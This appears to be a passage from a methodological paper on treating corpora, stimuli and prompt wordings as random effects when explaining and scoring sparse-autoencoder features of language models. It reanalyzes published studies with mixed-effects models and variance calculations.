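Another complaint was that the correction makes real effects harder to find. In the example, if nouns really had a 30-millisecond advantage, min F′ would detect it only about 40% of the time. Testing an unlimited number of people would raise this to just over 50%, because the squared error from words would still be 200. Keeping the 20 people and doubling both word lists would give about the same detection rate, because the squared error from words would fall to 100 and the total squared error would be 200.

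Min F′ can also be too strict. Forster and Dickinson found that it misses too many real differences when words vary little, or when people vary little in how much they favor one word type. With neither kind of variation, its false positive rate fell to about 1% instead of the intended 5%.

Most of the lost power, however, comes from using too few words. Clark's remedy was to give each subject a different random set of words. The variation between words then becomes part of the variation between subjects, and the ordinary F ratio is correct. In the example this takes 400 words instead of 20. Leaving aside noise in single responses, the squared error from words falls from 200 to 200/20 = 10, the total falls to 110, and F would be 8.2. The chance of detecting the 30-millisecond advantage rises to nearly 80% with the same 20 people and the same number of responses. Baguley notes that this is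 easy to set up when a computer can draw from a large pool of words. When every subject has to see the same words, researchers can now estimate the variation between subjects and between words in one model with crossed random effects.

### Beyond words

In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's criticism from words to everything an experimenter holds constant but means to generalize over, and blamed this error for many of psychology's failed replications. For example, a study of whether thinking about cleanliness makes people's moral judgments less severe might use one set of cleanliness words, one set of stories to judge, one wording of the instructions and one laboratory. The statistics usually account only for variation between subjects, yet the researchers draw a conclusion about cleanliness and moral judgment in general.

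Daniel Lakens, who reviewed the paper and posted his review on a blog, objected that Yarkoni had the scientific process backwards. Lakens argued that researchers first propose a claim such as "cleanliness reduces the severity of moral judgments", then deduce a prediction and test it, rather than deriving the claim from their data. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he denied that anyone can argue from particular observations to the truth of a general theory, so in his view psychologists aren't making the generalization that Yarkoni criticizes.

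Yarkoni, in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, answered that a failed prediction can refute a theory, but psychologists mostly report successful predictions. "If the theory is true, we will see P; we see P; so the theory is true" is an invalid argument, which Yarkoni compares to inferring that God loves us all from the fact that the sky is blue. The inference becomes reasonable if P would be unlikely were the theory false, but to show this the researcher has to rule out other causes of P, including accidental differences between the stimuli in the two conditions. The researcher therefore still has to ask whether other stimuli would have given the same result.

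Yarkoni's argument is stronger than Lakens's, and Lakens's defense would help even less with explanations of features. An explainer that reads ten top examples and writes "activates on idioms" is generalizing from observations. The scoring step is closer to what Lakens describes, since the explanation exists before the scorer uses it to predict activations. Failing that test can refute the explanation, but passing it doesn't show that the explanation generalizes beyond the kind of text tested, which is the problem Yarkoni raises. An explanation that is true only of encyclopedia articles would also pass a test on encyclopedia articles.

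Yarkoni's position is difficult to apply because researchers can't vary every detail of an experiment. Some details don't seem to need varying. To use Ball and colleagues' example, nobody thinks an experiment has to be repeated with the experimenter wearing different socks. Researchers have to judge which details are harmless, and they mostly rely on their experience with people.

### Counting mangoes with GPT-4

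Ball and colleagues tested how well that experience carries over to language models. They gave GPT-4 simple tasks with a definite right answer. In one, they generated random lists of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how many times "mango" appeared. They ran 500 trials for each combination of list length and condition. One condition put the question after the list instead of before it. Another replaced the words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", and a third made "mango" 70% of the list on average, instead of half.

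| Items in list | Question first | Question last | Other words | 70% mangoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% | 17.6% |

Someone who used only the original question with 20-item lists would have reported 48.2%, with a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. That margin is correct for other random lists of mangoes and peaches, but it doesn't cover other changes to the prompt. Moving the question to the end changed the result by 28 points, and changing the words lowered it by almost 19.

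The effects also changed from one setting to another. Having more mangoes lowered accuracy on lists of up to 20 items and raised it on longer ones. In other tasks, attaching a person's name to each of 21 numbers lowered GPT-4's accuracy at sorting them from 88% to 15% but raised its accuracy at finding their median from 36% to 66%. A researcher couldn't have corrected for the names by adding or subtracting a constant.

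GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the percentages are of historical interest. Ball and colleagues were more interested in how far a measured accuracy generalizes than in whether GPT-4 could count. They concluded that intuitions about people are a poor guide to which changes will affect a model's accuracy.

Ball and colleagues tested only two wordings, which is enough to show that wording matters but too few to estimate well how much it matters in general. If the two were a random sample, the average accuracy for 20-item lists would be 62%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 178 percentage points. They suggest generating many rewordings automatically and measuring how much the results vary, which would give a margin of error that reflects the variation between wordings.

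### One corpus as a fixed effect

A researcher who tests an explanation on one corpus and then states it without qualification has treated the corpus as a fixed effect. The passages may be a random sample of that corpus, just as the subjects in an experiment may be a random sample of people, but there is only one corpus. Neuron 221 in BERT closely matches Coleman's thought experiment. A researcher using the Quora questions would have labeled it differently from one using Wikipedia, and each could have confirmed their label on new sentences from the same source.

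Suppose a scorer uses an explanation to classify 1,000 random passages from Wikipedia and gets 80% right. The usual 95% margin of error is 2.5 percentage points. Now suppose the explanation's true accuracy varies between corpora with a standard deviation of 10 points. As an estimate of its average accuracy across corpora, 80% has a margin of about 20 points, and testing 100,000 Wikipedia passages instead of 1,000 would barely reduce it. Testing 100 passages from each of ten corpora, still 1,000 in total, would reduce it to about 8 points. It would also let the researcher estimate the variation between corpora, which is impossible with only one corpus.

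Researchers rarely test an explanation for significance, so Clark's points about correcting F1 and keeping the error rate at 5% usually don't apply directly. Min F′ wouldn't fit the data anyway, because it assumes that every subject responds to every word, whereas each passage belongs to a single corpus.

Adding significance tests wouldn't help much either. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, points out that people never choose words at random, so with enough text almost any two things in a corpus are significantly related. With a million independent tokens, a correlation of 0.002 between a feature's activation and some property of the text would be significant at the 5% level but useless as an explanation.

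The rest of the argument doesn't depend on statistical testing. A sample supports generalization only over the things that varied in it, whether the result is an F ratio or a one-line description. The same limit applies to anything else the researcher holds constant while testing a feature, such as passage length or the explainer's prompt.

Clark's correction widens the margin of error to allow for the chance that the chosen words are unrepresentative. It doesn't correct the bias from picking examples by their activation. Even top examples from 50 corpora would only support a claim about strong activations in those 50 kinds of text.

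The old objection about random draws is also harder to answer for corpora than for words. An experimenter could draw nouns at random from a dictionary, which lists most of the nouns in English. Nobody has a list of all corpora, and researchers use those that somebody happened to compile and release. Ten of them might all consist of edited English prose from the web, and the spread of an explanation's scores across them would then be a poor guide to how it does on chat logs or computer code.

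Treating the corpus as fixed is correct in some studies. A company that wants to use a feature only to flag messages in its own customer-service chats can test it only on those chats. A single corpus can also refute a general claim, as Baguley notes of single stimuli. If a feature described as "activates only on idioms" responds strongly to tables of football results in one corpus, the description is wrong, even if that corpus is unusual.

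## Mixed-effects models of a feature's activations

Min F′ can't handle passages that each belong to a single corpus, but mixed-effects models can. A mixed-effects model is a regression with both fixed and random effects. It estimates in one analysis, instead of two, how much each random factor, such as subjects or words, adds to the variation in the data. Many language researchers learned about these models from a 2008 article by Baayen, Davidson and Bates, which *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) calls a first major introduction. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) made the case for them to social psychologists by reanalyzing some well-known data sets.

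### From a plain regression to random slopes

Suppose a researcher draws passages at random from several corpora and has a language model judge, without seeing any activations, whether each one contains an idiom. Let $y_i$ be the idiom feature's activation on passage $i$ (say, the highest activation of any token), and let $x_i$ be 1 if the passage fits the explanation and −1 if it doesn't. A plain regression is

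$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + e_i$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is half the difference in average activation between passages that fit and passages that don't. If the averages are 4 and 1, the slope is 1.5, and the intercept $\beta_0$, halfway between them, is 2.5. The error $e_i$ covers everything else that affects the activation.

This regression ignores which corpus a passage came from, so it can find a relation that doesn't exist. For example, a feature that responds to a chatty tone might average 2 on chat logs and 0 on encyclopedia articles, with or without an idiom. If 80% of the chats and 20% of the articles contain an idiom, then in a sample with equal numbers of each, the passages with idioms will average 1.6 and the others 0.4. The regression gives a positive slope, although idioms make no difference within either corpus. A random intercept largely solves this problem by giving each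 corpus its own typical level of activation, so that the slope comes mostly from comparing passages within the same corpus.

Corpora can also differ in slope. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain the difference with a pet-food company that tests two recipes on seven cats. Some cats eat more than others at every meal, which doesn't favor either recipe. But a cat may also prefer one recipe, and if several happen to prefer the same one, that recipe will look better even if cats in general like both equally. In the same way, idioms might raise a feature's activation a lot in novels and not at all in computer code, and a random slope allows the effect to vary between corpora like this.

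Passages from the same document also tend to resemble each other, so the model needs a term for the document too. For passage $i$ from document $k$ in corpus $c$, the full model is

$$y_i = \beta_0 + b_{0c} + d_k + (\beta_1 + b_{1c})\,x_i + e_i$$

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $\beta_0$ | typical activation in an average corpus |
| $b_{0c}$ | how far the activation in corpus $c$ is above or below that (random intercept) |
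| $d_k$ | how far the activation in document $k$ is above or below the level of its corpus |
| $\beta_1$ | average slope across corpora |
| $b_{1c}$ | how far the slope in corpus $c$ is above or below the average (random slope) |
| $e_i$ | whatever is particular to the passage |

The two $\beta$s are fixed effects. The model assumes that each of the other terms comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and it estimates each distribution's standard deviation. The important ones here are $\tau$, the standard deviation of the slopes between corpora, and $\sigma$, the standard deviation of $e_i$. In lme4, a widely used R package, the whole model is one line: `y ~ x + (1 + x | corpus) + (1 | document)`.

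Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the researcher uses 100 passages from each of four corpora, half of them with idioms. Activation is measured in units that make $\sigma$ equal to 1. The slopes are 0.7 in novels, 0.4 in chats, 0.1 on Wikipedia and 0 in code. They average 0.3, and their variance is 0.10. Chance differences between passages would produce a variance of about 1/100 = 0.01 even if all four true slopes were equal. The remaining 0.09 is an estimate of $\tau^2$, so $\tau$ is about 0.3.

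Dataset dependence appears in this model as a slope that is positive on average but varies widely between corpora. If the average slope $\beta_1$ and the between-corpus standard deviation $\tau$ are both 0.3, the slope is negative in about one corpus in six, meaning that idioms there go with lower activation. The explanation "activates on idioms" gives only the sign of $\beta_1$.

The model also moves each corpus's estimated slope toward the average, because a slope estimated from a few passages could be extreme by chance. The adjusted slope keeps a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n)$ of its original distance from the average, where $n$ is the number of passages. With 100 passages the share is 90%, and the estimate for novels drops only from 0.7 to 0.66. With 20 passages the share would be 64%, and the estimate would drop to 0.56.

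### The standard error of the average slope

The slope that a researcher measures in corpus $c$ is $\beta_1 + b_{1c}$ plus noise. With $n$ passages, half of which fit the explanation, the noise has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The variance of the measured slope around $\beta_1$ is therefore $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Averaging over $J$ corpora of equal size divides this by $J$, and since $Jn$ is the total number of passages $N$,

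$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

The random intercepts don't appear, because each corpus supplies both kinds of passage and its overall level cancels out. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) makes the same point about experiments in which each person takes part in both conditions. The standard error of the effect depends on how much the condition's effect varies between people, but not on how much their overall responses vary.

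With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the formula gives:

| Corpora | Passages from each | $\tau^2/J$ | $\sigma^2/N$ | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 | 0.08 |

Twenty corpora with 20 passages each give a much more precise estimate than one corpus with 10,000 passages, while using a twenty-fifth of the text. Adding passages from the same corpus reduces only the second term, which is already negligible in the first row. A researcher with only that corpus would not see the problem, because an ordinary regression on the 10,000 passages would give a standard error of 0.01.

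The formula is approximate. If only 5% of passages contain an idiom, the second term is about five times as large. If the property belongs to the whole document, as a chatty tone usually does, differences between documents no longer cancel, and the variance gains a third term, the variance between documents divided by the number of documents. If documents vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the 400 passages in the second row come from 40 documents, the standard error rises from 0.16 to 0.18.

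For the four invented slopes, the plain regression on all 400 passages gives an average slope of 0.3 with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The mixed model gives the same average with an interval of −0.2 to 0.8. The mixed model's interval is wider partly because its standard error is larger, and partly because the researcher estimates that error from only four slopes and so must multiply it by 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96.

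### The ceiling that few stimuli put on power

Adding passages lowers the chance of missing a real effect only up to a point, because it doesn't shrink $\tau^2/J$. In *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments*, Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) showed this for studies where every participant responds to the same stimuli. As the number of participants grows, power (the probability of detecting a real effect) typically approaches a maximum below 100%, which depends on the stimuli and can be low.

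In the idiom example, if the true average slope is 0.3, a test at the 5% level on four corpora of 100 passages each would detect it about 27% of the time. Unlimited text from the same four corpora would raise this only to 29%. Spreading the original 400 passages over twenty corpora would raise it to about 92%.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalyzed brain scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three geometric shapes. The standard analysis treats the people as random and the pictures as fixed. It found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more to faces than to shapes, with an estimated difference 26 times its standard error (z = 26). It also responded more to angry faces than to fearful ones (z = 3.3). Adding a random effect for each picture reduced these z values to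 2.8 and 0.7. The estimates stayed about the same but became much less certain.

The researchers then divided the whole brain into 100 regions. In the standard analysis, 59 regions passed a threshold of z = 3 for faces compared with shapes, and 27 passed for angry compared with fearful faces. Adding random effects for pictures reduced these counts to 2 and 0.

The other regions may still respond differently to faces and shapes, but the new analysis shows that the experiment had too few pictures to support that general claim. The fusiform face area, which is named for its response to faces, went from z = 31 to a nonsignificant result. Its response varied so much from one face to another that 20 faces and three shapes weren't enough to establish a general difference.

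Another task in the same project supports this reading. In the arithmetic condition, people solved problems that a computer picked from a set of more than 7,000, while in the story condition nearly everyone heard the same six stories. Adding random effects for the stimuli lowered the average z value by 4% for arithmetic and by 45% for stories. Most imaging studies are more like the story condition. In a random sample of 100 imaging experiments, Westfall and colleagues judged that 63 should have treated their stimuli as random, and they knew of no earlier study that had modeled people and stimuli together as crossed random factors.

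### How many random effects to include

Leaving random slopes out of a mixed model can be worse than not using a mixed model at all. Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 subjects and 12 or 24 items, in which the true average effect was zero but the effect varied between subjects and between items. At the 5% level, models with only random intercepts gave false positives 40% to 50% of the time, compared with about 6% to 7% for models that also had random slopes. The F1 analysis, which doesn't use a mixed model and ignores variation between items, gave false positives 14% to 18% of the time.

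In the idiom example, an intercept-only model lets the corpora have different levels but assumes they all have the same slope, so it treats 400 passages as 400 pieces of evidence about that slope. Its standard error would be about 0.05, when the real one is 0.16. If idioms made no difference on average, the slope would still come out significant about half the time.

Barr and colleagues therefore recommended "maximal" models, which include every random slope that the design allows. Of the 20 articles with mixed models that they found in recent volumes of the *Journal of Memory and Language*, only three used maximal models. Six used only random intercepts, and another six didn't say which random effects they had used.

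Bates and colleagues replied that maximal models often have more parameters than the data can support. Barr and colleagues had analyzed an experiment with three factors, 56 subjects and 32 items. Its maximal model has 72 variances and correlations for subjects and items, but Bates and colleagues found that the data supported only four of them. The software had still estimated all 72, and the estimates looked reasonable.

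Unnecessary random slopes also reduce power. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) simulated experiments with 50 subjects and 20 items in which the effect was real and the same for everyone. The maximal model detected the effect 36.4% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the intercept-only model. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues recommend starting from the maximal model and removing random effects as long as the fit doesn't get noticeably worse.

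Each side's main numbers come from conditions that favor it. Barr and colleagues drew their random slopes from a wide range, and Bates and colleagues object that the simulated effects and correlations were larger than in real data. The 9-point loss of power comes from the worst case for maximal models, in which the slopes don't vary. In the real experiments that Bates and colleagues reanalyzed, both kinds of model led to the same conclusions about the effects of interest. Psycholinguists still disagree. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension of Novel L2-Accented Talkers*, a study of how people understand foreign accents, calls random effects a major area of uncertainty and divergence.

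For features the decision is easier, because the variation between corpora is what the researcher wants to know about. Four corpora often won't be enough to show that the slopes differ, and a rule that drops any term the data can't confirm would then remove the corpus slope and return the narrow interval of the plain regression. Bates and colleagues themselves warn that dropping a term doesn't mean its variance is zero. If a model is too complex to fit, less important terms can go first, such as the correlation between intercepts and slopes. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of rule learning in infants at many laboratories, set the order for removing terms before the analysis. Slopes for laboratories were to be removed early, before most of the slopes for individual infants. That makes sense for a study about infants, but someone studying dataset dependence should remove the slope for corpora last.

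### Averages that hide opposite effects

Researchers already use mixed models to study the performance of language models. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) use them to compare two systems on the same test sentences. A random effect for each sentence accounts for some sentences being harder for both systems. The data can also include many training runs with different settings, so the conclusion isn't limited to one run of each system. Hagmann et al. also add terms for properties such as readability, to see whether the better system is better on all kinds of text.

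Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, used random slopes to study why language models do worse in some languages than in others. They tested seven open models on 15 sets of questions in up to 63 languages. One possible cause was tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens a model uses per word in a language. On reasoning questions, the average effect of fertility on accuracy was not clearly different from zero, so an analysis without random slopes would have suggested that fertility doesn't matter. But the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in fertility varied between models with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and this variation made up 12.1% of the variance in scores.

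A standard deviation estimated from only seven models is imprecise. Even if Uppadhyay and colleagues had measured each model's slope perfectly, the usual 95% interval for a standard deviation of 6 points would run from about 4 to 13. They also acknowledge that the individual models' slopes depend heavily on the assumptions of the analysis.

Differences between languages were easier to explain, because the data covered 63 of them. On knowledge questions, accuracy varied between languages with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Adding properties of the languages to the model, such as script, language family and distance from English, reduced the unexplained standard deviation to 3.5 points, so these properties accounted for about 79% of the variance between languages. A researcher could likewise test whether a corpus's formality or subject matter predicts a feature's slope in that corpus,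 but this would take dozens of corpora.

Averages can also mislead in steering experiments, where researchers add a fixed vector to a layer's activations to push the model's answers in some direction. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes a steering experiment on questions about gun rights. Averaged over the questions, the effect grew smoothly with steering strength, but for a significant fraction of individual questions the answers moved the opposite way.

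A larger sample does not prevent this. Suppose steering raises the probability of the intended answer by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the average is about 0.01, so the average effect is clearly positive. But if the effects are normally distributed, steering lowers the probability of the intended answer on about a quarter of the questions.

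Random slopes are easy to estimate in steering experiments because a researcher can ask the model the same question at many steering strengths and fit a slope for each question. Judd and colleagues note that when each person in a psychology experiment sees each condition only once, differences between people's slopes cannot be separated from noise.

The note's other example is an SAE feature that seemed important for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Interfering with the feature affected the model's answers on average across all the prompts, which supported the idea that the model uses it for this task. But the feature was involved only when the repeated name comes first, as "John" does here, and not when the prompt begins "When Mary and John". Since these are the only two orders, a researcher would include order as a fixed effect and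 let the feature's effect differ between them.

That works only if the researcher thinks of the order of the names. The note recommends reporting an effect's variance along with its average, since the variance can reveal a problem before anyone knows the cause. It also warns that testing possible explanations until one fits will eventually produce a false one.

### Zeros and heavy tails

The model in the idiom example assumes that activations are normally distributed around their expected value. This is a reasonable approximation for BERT's neurons, which have some value on every sentence, but a bad one for an SAE feature, which is zero on most tokens and occasionally very high. A straight line fitted to such data can predict negative activations, which are impossible, and a few extreme passages can determine its slope.

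A two-part model handles the zeros separately. The first part predicts whether the feature activates at all, and the second predicts how strongly it does so when it activates:

$$\log\frac{P(y_i > 0)}{P(y_i = 0)} = \alpha_0 + a_{0c} + (\alpha_1 + a_{1c})\,x_i$$

$$\log y_i = \gamma_0 + g_{0c} + (\gamma_1 + g_{1c})\,x_i + e_i \quad \text{if } y_i > 0$$

Each part has its own intercept and slope for every corpus, and both parts can include a term for documents. The logarithm in the second part reduces the influence of extreme values.

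The separation also shows differences that a model of average activation would not. Suppose the feature activates on 40% of the idiom passages in a chat corpus, with an average activation of 5 on those 40%, and on 10% of the idiom passages in a news corpus, with an average of 20 on those 10%. The average over all idiom passages is 2 in both corpora, but "activates on idioms" is wrong for 60% of the idioms in the chats and 90% of those in the news. The news passages would also dominate a list of top examples.

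A two-part model needs a lot of text. In van der Ben and colleagues' Pile sample, nearly half of the features that activated did so on fewer than ten passages. So few activations are not enough to estimate how activation strength depends on other variables, let alone how that relation differs between corpora. For such features, a researcher may be able to fit only the first part of the model.

### Too few corpora

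Most studies of features use between one and four corpora. Four can be enough to show that slopes vary, but they give only a rough estimate of how much. If the researcher knew the four slopes exactly and their standard deviation was 0.3, the 95% interval for $\tau$ would be 0.17 to 1.12. With twenty corpora and the same standard deviation, it would be 0.23 to 0.44.

One remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. A prior that makes values of $\tau$ above 1 unlikely would lower the top of the first interval. Uppadhyay and colleagues used similar priors, which favor small standard deviations without excluding large ones. But with only four corpora, the result will depend noticeably on the prior, so the researcher should try several and report how much the result changes.

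A researcher can run thousands of features on the same corpora and use the results to set priors, which psychologists can rarely do. Results from other features can show how much slopes usually vary between corpora, though they are no evidence about the idiom feature's average slope. Four corpora give a very poor estimate of $\tau^2$ for one feature, but the average over 1,000 features would be accurate to within about 5% if the features varied independently. That average would apply only to corpora that differ as much as those four. If all four are edited English prose, all 1,000 estimates will probably be too low.

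Another remedy is to resample whole corpora, which avoids assuming a normal distribution. The researcher draws four corpora with replacement from the original four, keeps all their passages, computes the average slope, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty in the average slope. Yan and colleagues' method for testing the stability of explanations resamples single inputs instead, so it treats the corpora as fixed.

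Resampling corpora works well with twenty corpora but badly with four, because there are only 35 different sets of four to draw and the standard error comes out about 13% too small on average. With one corpus, the standard error would be zero. For the slopes 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, resampling gives a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.55, which excludes zero, while the mixed model's interval runs from −0.2 to 0.8. Resampling could not have produced a negative average here, because none of the four slopes is negative.

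### Corpora as random draws

Neither remedy makes the corpora a random sample. Westfall and colleagues argue that a factor can be treated as random if other levels could have served the purpose just as well, even if the researcher chose the levels carefully. By this definition, corpora are random in most studies of features, since a researcher who used Wikipedia and the Pile could usually have used other corpora. But the definition only determines which analysis fits the claim. It doesn't make the corpora representative, and $\tau$ describes the variation among corpora like those in the study.

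Corpora may also not be independent. Two of the four in the BERT study came from Wikipedia and were nearly two samples from one population. If two of four corpora have practically the same slope, the variance of the average slope is $0.375\tau^2$ instead of $0.25\tau^2$, as if there were fewer than three independent corpora. The model treats the two as independent unless the researcher specifies that they belong together, for example by adding a level for the source above the level for the corpus.

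$\beta_1$ also weights every corpus equally, which may not match any population of interest. A company whose traffic is 90% code and 10% chat would do better to treat those two kinds of text as fixed and weight them by their share of traffic. With the invented slopes of 0 for code and 0.4 for chat, the slope for its traffic is 0.04, compared with an average of 0.3 across the four corpora.

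## How much explanations and scores change with the corpus and the draw

The idiom example used made-up slopes. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much real scores change when one part of the pipeline changes and the rest stays the same. They ran five experiments on SAEs for each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, which is about fifty times as large.

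| What changed | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| Corpus | the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw | five random selections of ten passages from the feature's top 100 |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini |
| Wording | the original explanation and three paraphrases |
| SAE architecture | three common types of SAE |

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. Each condition had between 100 and 267 features.

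Every draw comes from the top 100 of the 10,000 passages in the probe set. The experiment therefore tests whether it matters which strong activations a researcher happens to look at. It doesn't test the effect of including moderate ones, because no draw contains a passage from further down the ranking.

### Intraclass correlation and top-k lift

If scores measure something about features, a feature that scores well once should score well again. The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses how far this holds:

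$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across conditions. If these are 0.04 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.8. Van der Ben and colleagues call values from 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor. An estimate can be slightly negative when there is no agreement. The ICC can be low because the scores are noisy or because all the features are about equally good.

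People often use scores to pick out the most interpretable features, so the other measure compares top-$k$ lists. If $A$ and $B$ are the $k$ best-scoring features under two conditions, their Jaccard index is the intersection over union of the two lists. Two random lists from $N$ features would have an index of about $k/(2N-k)$. The lift is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \bigg/ \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

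With 250 features, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 features on average, and their expected index is 10/490, or 0.02. Two lists that share five features have an index of 5/15 and a lift of 16.

### Steady averages, unsteady features

These are the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
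| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Every value in the corpus and draw rows is poor, but average scores hide most of this. Across the four corpora, Pythia's average simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71, and its average detection score between 0.66 and 0.69. An average can stay steady while features swap ranks, just as averages hid opposite effects in the steering experiments.

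The top-ten lists confirm that features change rank between corpora. For simulation on Pythia, the lift between corpora was 0.7 (95% interval 0 to 2.6), so the ten best features in one corpus were no more likely than random ones to be among the ten best in another. Even at the upper end of the interval, two lists would share only one or two features. The detection lists overlapped more, sharing about two features in ten on Pythia and four in ten on Apertus.

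Rewording an explanation had much less effect. For detection on Pythia, the top-ten lists for different wordings shared about nine features. The test passages were the same for every wording, so the scorer evidently gives similar answers when the passages and the explanation's meaning stay the same. Fuzzing was the exception, but its scores mostly averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so there was little difference between features to measure.

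The passages used for testing therefore look like the main source of instability between draws. For example, the explainer described one Pythia feature as algebraic equations, or something close, in all five draws. The feature's simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the explanation can't be what changed, and they found that the similarity of explanations is useless as a warning sign in general.

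Simulation scores may be so noisy because each is computed from only a few texts. The paper describes the score as token-level, but the prompt in its appendix has the scorer give one number per text. If the score is a correlation over roughly 20 texts, its standard error is about 0.2, which would account for most of the spread between features within a single draw.

The average simulation scores also varied more between draws than random selection explains. On Pythia, the averages for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Random differences in the chosen passages should nearly cancel out over more than 200 features, leaving averages within a few hundredths of each other. On Apertus, the averages were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, so the draws ranked the same way on both models. Something common to all features must have differed between draws, perhaps because the same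 random seed picked the same positions in every feature's ranking.

The type of ICC used for the draws counts such a shift as noise. Removing the shift, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the simulation ICC from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus. So the negative values are partly an artifact, but the scores still distinguish poorly between features.

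### Labels that change with the corpus

The explanations themselves changed more between corpora than between draws. One Apertus feature received these four descriptions:

| Corpus | Explanation | Simulation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pile | headings, titles or introductory sections | 0.68 |
| C4 | physical properties and processes of objects | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | attribution of statements or beliefs | 0.82 |
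| GitHub code | assembly language, including comments | 0.82 |

This SAE feature shows the same pattern as neuron 221, this time with scores. Each description does well on text from the corpus that produced it. The feature's scores hardly moved, so Van der Ben and colleagues list it as an example of stability. But it is a good reason not to use stable scores as evidence for a stable meaning.

Descriptions of another feature, in Pythia, were about bacteria and infections on the Pile, diseases on C4 and Wikipedia, and computer viruses in code. This variation is less troubling because a single broader description, such as "viruses and infections", might cover all of them.

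It is harder to say how much of the instability is due to the corpora. Changing the corpus also changes the examples and test passages, and the different draws show that this alone can reorder the features. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the Pile and C4 to sampling, arguing that specialized features can't explain it because both corpora are general web text. That seems plausible, but they didn't include a second sample of the Pile, put through the same procedure as the other corpora, as a control. The BERT study had such a control in its two sets of Wikipedia sentences.

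### What the variance shares compare

The study's main result is that pipeline choices account for more variance in scores than SAE architecture does. According to the main text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while on Apertus the corpus accounts for 50% of the variance in detection scores and architecture for 11%. A table in the appendix gives these figures as 50%, 46% and 15%, but pipeline choices still account for more variance than architecture.

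According to the appendix, the model behind these variance components adds up one constant for each feature, corpus, draw, explainer and architecture. It has no random slope, so it can't represent a corpus raising some features' scores and lowering others', which is the effect the rest of the study is about. The appendix also lists no term for residual noise, and the shares in the table add up to about 100% without including any for differences between features.

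The variance shares in the table can't be what the model describes. Pythia's average simulation scores differ between corpora with a standard deviation of about 0.06, while scores for features within one corpus differ with a standard deviation of 0.26 to 0.42. One constant per corpus could therefore explain about 3% of that variance, but the table lists 38%.

A different calculation comes close to the published numbers. For each pipeline choice, take the variance of a single feature's score across the versions. For architecture, take the variance of the three average scores. Using the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs for simulation on Pythia, this gives:

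| Source | This calculation | Published share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 41% | 38% |
| Draw | 46% | 50% |
| Explainer | 5% | 5% |
| Wording | 5% | 4% |
| Architecture | 2% | 2% |

If this is roughly how the shares arose, the comparison almost guaranteed architecture a smaller share. The pipeline shares include all the noise in individual features' scores. A feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so the architecture share includes only differences between averages over many features, where most of that noise cancels out.

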